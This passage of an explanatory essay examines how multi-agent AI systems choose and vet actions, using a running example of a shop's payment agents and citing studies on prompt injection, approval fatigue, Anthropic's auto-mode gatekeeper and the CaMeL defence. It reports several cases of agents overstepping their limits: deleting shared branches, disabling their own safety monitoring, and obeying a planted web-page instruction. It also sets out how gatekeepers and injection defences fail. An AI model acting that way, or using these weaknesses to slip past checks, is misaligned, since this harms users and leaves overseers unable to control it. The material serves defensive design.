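A worker bypasses the arbiter when it acts on its own initiative, as the one in the shop did when it began storing card numbers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a similar example, adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old copies of a program, and the agent started deleting copies on a shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own computer. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported in October that two OpenAI agents had interpreted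 routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, which nobody had chosen to do.

Sometimes a component acts while it is still supposed to be gathering information. In one run by Mao and colleagues, the orchestrator asked four subagents to read a web page. One of them followed an instruction on the page and changed a phone number in a contacts file before it had received any work to carry out. A developer can prevent this by giving proposers read-only access and withholding the tools that make changes until the arbiter has chosen.

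Late corrections seldom undo the damage. When the orchestrator heard from all four subagents and received contradicting evidence, the risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator corrected course before the first action, and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

### Four possible arbiters

These failures affect some arbiters more than others. For example, an arbiter made of a few lines of code isn't vulnerable to planted instructions, but it also can't assess whether a plan is sensible.

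| Arbiter | What it can judge | Speed | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | What the owner wants, and plans in plain language | Minutes to days | Approves out of habit |
| A language model | Almost any written proposal, including ones nobody foresaw | Seconds | Believes persuasive text, or misjudges what the user has permitted |
| Fixed code | Conditions that someone wrote down in advance | Almost instant | Misses whatever its author didn't foresee |
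| A panel | Whatever its members can judge | As slow as its slowest member, or slower if they discuss | Members make the same mistakes |

### People and approval fatigue

The best data on people come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which traditionally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To test whether they are, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command.

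Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline known as approval fatigue. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic was making the case for a product that replaces manual approval. Still, a person would have to be several times more careful than these testers to be a dependable arbiter of individual commands.

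Many users don't want to be the arbiter. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off.

People reject 39% of the plans an agent shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the rejected plans were dangerous, and users probably turned many down for being clumsy or off the point. But the figure shows that people read plans and object to them, so choosing between the retries and the rewrite is a much better use of the owner's time than approving each command in either.

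### Models as gatekeepers

Anthropic's auto mode replaces manual approval with a model that judges any action that could do real damage. Like Scientist AI, the guard that Bengio proposed, this model evaluates actions and can veto them. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to err on the side of blocking, and then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged.

The model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with the paid testers. An earlier version did somewhat worse when Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, missing 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions.

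In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't permit the agent to overwrite the work's history. The shop's arbiter could make the same mistake by reading "reduce failed payments" as permission to switch off the fraud check.

A separate evaluation of planted instructions provides limited evidence about the gatekeeper, because the models resisted nearly all of these attacks without it. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, and only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no gatekeeper.

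The gatekeeper reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text that its tools return. Anthropic leaves these out because an agent might talk the gatekeeper into a bad decision, and including them did make it worse at catching unwanted actions. This counts against the idea that an arbiter should read the planner's whole trace so that a handover loses nothing. However, the gatekeeper judges whether the user permitted an action, which depends mostly on what the user said and what the action does. An arbiter that has to choose between the retries and the rewrite needs to know what the planners found out.

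A developer could therefore use one model that reads the evidence and chooses, and another that never sees the arguments and can only refuse.

### Fixed code and CaMeL

Orchestrators written in code, like Bernstein's, mostly schedule tasks that someone else has chosen. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2025, gives code a larger role. It fixes the plan before the system reads anything that an outsider could have written. Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent to read yesterday's payment log, count the failures by cause and email the totals to the owner:

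1. A planning model reads the request and a description of the available tools, but nothing else. It writes a short program that opens the log, sorts the failures, counts them and sends the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It stores the contents of the log under a name, and the planning model never sees them.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the log entries and returns the cause of each failure.
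4. The interpreter records where each piece of data came from, and passes this record on to anything computed from it.
5. Before each use of a tool, fixed rules check these records. They can allow the email, refuse it or ask the owner, for example if the address came from the log.

If a customer plants an instruction in the log to switch off the fraud check, it has no effect, because the program has no such step and text in the log can't add one. But the planning model, rather than the code, chooses the plan. It proposes a plan and immediately commits the system to it, and the code then enforces it.

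Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how often planted instructions succeeded in systems with several agents. They compared systems with no defence, systems that ran CaMeL separately in each agent, and systems that ran a new version of CaMeL that also keeps outside text out of the instructions agents send each other.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
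| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The strongest models had little room to improve on this test. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and a determined attacker would adapt them to the model. CaMeL's protection against added steps has the advantage of not depending on how persuasive the planted text is.

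However, agents using CaMeL finish less of their work. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the failures happened because the program was already fixed when the agent learned that it needed another step. In the shop, an agent that discovered a bank's system had been down couldn't retry the cards unless its program already included that step.

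Results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as handling email and bank payments, vary widely. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL completed 67% of tasks. In a rerun for *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that much of the protection came from runs that stopped early. Of 5,581 runs that were safe but useless, 4,706 had used at most two tools. *SecureClaw* and *MetaPermit* both propose rival defences, and *MetaPermit* used a model that often failed to produce a program CaMeL could run, so their figures probably understate what a stronger planning model would achieve.

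CaMeL also makes agents slower and uses more tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, its median token use was about 2.8 times that of an undefended agent. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured an average of 165 seconds per task with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 105 seconds with Llama 3.3 70B, at least ten times as long as without a defence.

Even when the steps are fixed, the data that goes into them can still change. A planted line might not be able to add an email to the plan, but it could change the address on one already there. The rules in step 5 exist to stop this, and they are hard to get right. In reruns for *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL blocked every attack with the rules on, but its usefulness collapsed. With the rules off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. Someone also has to write and maintain the rules, and every rule that ends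 in "ask the user" adds to approval fatigue, as Willison points out.

Outside text can also influence which branch of a program the system follows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to plan for whatever might appear. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with 4 on AgentDojo. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of the best models. A deceptive web page could still steer the system down a branch that suited the attacker, even though the planner had written every branch.

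CaMeL keeps outside text away from the planning model. This is harder to do for an arbiter, which has to read proposals to compare them, and good proposals draw on the logs. The shop could reduce the risk by having each planner fill in a form with numbers and choices from fixed lists. The form would leave little room for a planted instruction, but it would also make an unusual plan hard to explain.

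### Panels and second opinions

Consulting more components gives an orchestrator only limited protection against unsafe advice. In tasks where at least one subagent gave such advice, Mao and colleagues found that orchestrators adopted it 63.8% of the time when they could consult as few subagents as they liked, and 33.5% of the time when they had to consult all four. But the risk spread in 28.6% of tasks without this requirement, and the requirement reduced that share by only about five percentage points. The extra responses often supported the risky subagent. When orchestrators consulted all four, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks where one subagent recommended a dangerous action, but it determined the outcome in only 25.0%.

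These subagents could only advise, so a panel with the power to refuse might do better. A correction from a different model family was also more effective. The orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 3.3% of tasks after such a correction, compared with 24.0% after one from the same family.

A panel of a person and a model may block little more than the model alone. Anthropic's study allows a rough test because it reports how the testers and the gatekeeper judged the same commands. The gatekeeper blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. The testers blocked 6 of the remaining 116, or about 5%, well below their overall rate of 13.6%. If either could refuse, they would together have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the gatekeeper alone. The most likely reason is that some dangerous commands look harmless to both, the same problem that left nine model judges with the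 value of about two votes.

### A layered design for the shop

Each kind of arbiter fails differently, so it makes sense to give each one the part of the decision that suits it. Auto mode already partly does this. Simple rules let harmless actions through, a model judges the rest, and a person takes over after the model has refused three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Tallam and Miller suggest a similar system for CaMeL, with automatic approval for reading, quick confirmation for changes to the user's own files, and strict approval for anything irreversible. They hope fewer requests will mean less fatigue.

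For the shop, a layered design might work like this:

1. **Rival proposers.** Three planners with different leanings suggest ways to reduce failed payments. One of them may not propose any change to the payment code. All have read-only access, and each lists every step of its plan, its expected benefit and how to undo it.
2. **A model that chooses.** A model from another company compares the plans with each other and with doing nothing. It sees them in random order and without the planners' names.
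3. **Fixed rules that can only refuse.** Ordinary code rejects any plan or action that would change the fraud settings, store card numbers or send customer data outside the shop.
4. **A person for irreversible steps.** The owner approves the first batch of retries on real cards, and any deletion of payment records.
5. **A safe fallback.** After a refusal, the payment system stays as it is. The planners get one more attempt, and then the decision goes to the owner.

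Suppose a customer plants an instruction in the payment log to end the fraud check, and the planner that reads the log proposes doing so. The arbiter will probably choose the retries instead. If it doesn't, the rules block the plan, however persuasive the planner's argument is.

The rewrite is harder, because switching off the fraud check is only step fourteen of twenty. The code should check the whole list before work begins, since a refusal at step fourteen would leave the shop with its payment system half replaced. It also has to check each action as it happens, because workers don't always keep to the plan. The second check stops a worker that starts storing card numbers, even though no planner proposed it.

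| Layer | What it catches | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Rival proposers | A choice between one bad plan and nothing | Planners that all read the same tampered log |
| Model that chooses | Plans that fit the wording of the goal but not its purpose | Persuasive plans, and mistakes it shares with the planners |
| Fixed rules | Any forbidden change that the code can recognise, whoever asks for it | Harm that no rule describes |
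| Owner | Irreversible steps that the owner doesn't want | Steps approved out of habit or on the basis of a misleading summary |
| Fallback | Pressure to accept the least bad plan | The cost of leaving payments to fail |

A rule belongs in the third layer only if code can enforce it. In auto mode, the gatekeeper is supposed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outsider. But a model has to recognise such actions, so the rule is only as reliable as the model.

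A rough calculation illustrates what each layer contributes. Suppose the fixed rules cover 70% of harmful plans (an invented number), the arbiter misses 11% of the rest, as the gatekeeper did in Anthropic's study, and the owner catches 17% of what remains, like a tester early in a session. About 2.7% of harmful plans then get through, compared with 3.3% without the owner. However, the plans that no rule covers are likely to be unusual and therefore harder for the arbiter to catch too. If it misses 40% of them, about 10% of harmful plans get through.

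The owner's contribution looks small here because the 17% comes from people approving commands while doing other work. An owner who sees two or three decisions a week, each with its consequences explained in plain words, might catch far more, but none of these studies tested this.

Even a good plan can go wrong in a way that every layer allows. Suppose a bank takes a payment but is slow to confirm it, and the retry rule charges the customer again. The planner didn't account for this case, the arbiter has no evidence of it, and no rule forbids a second charge, because a retry is supposed to charge again. The owner approves the first batch, which happens to include no such case. Only monitoring would reveal the problem, once customers complained, and the shop would then need a way to stop the retries and refund the money.
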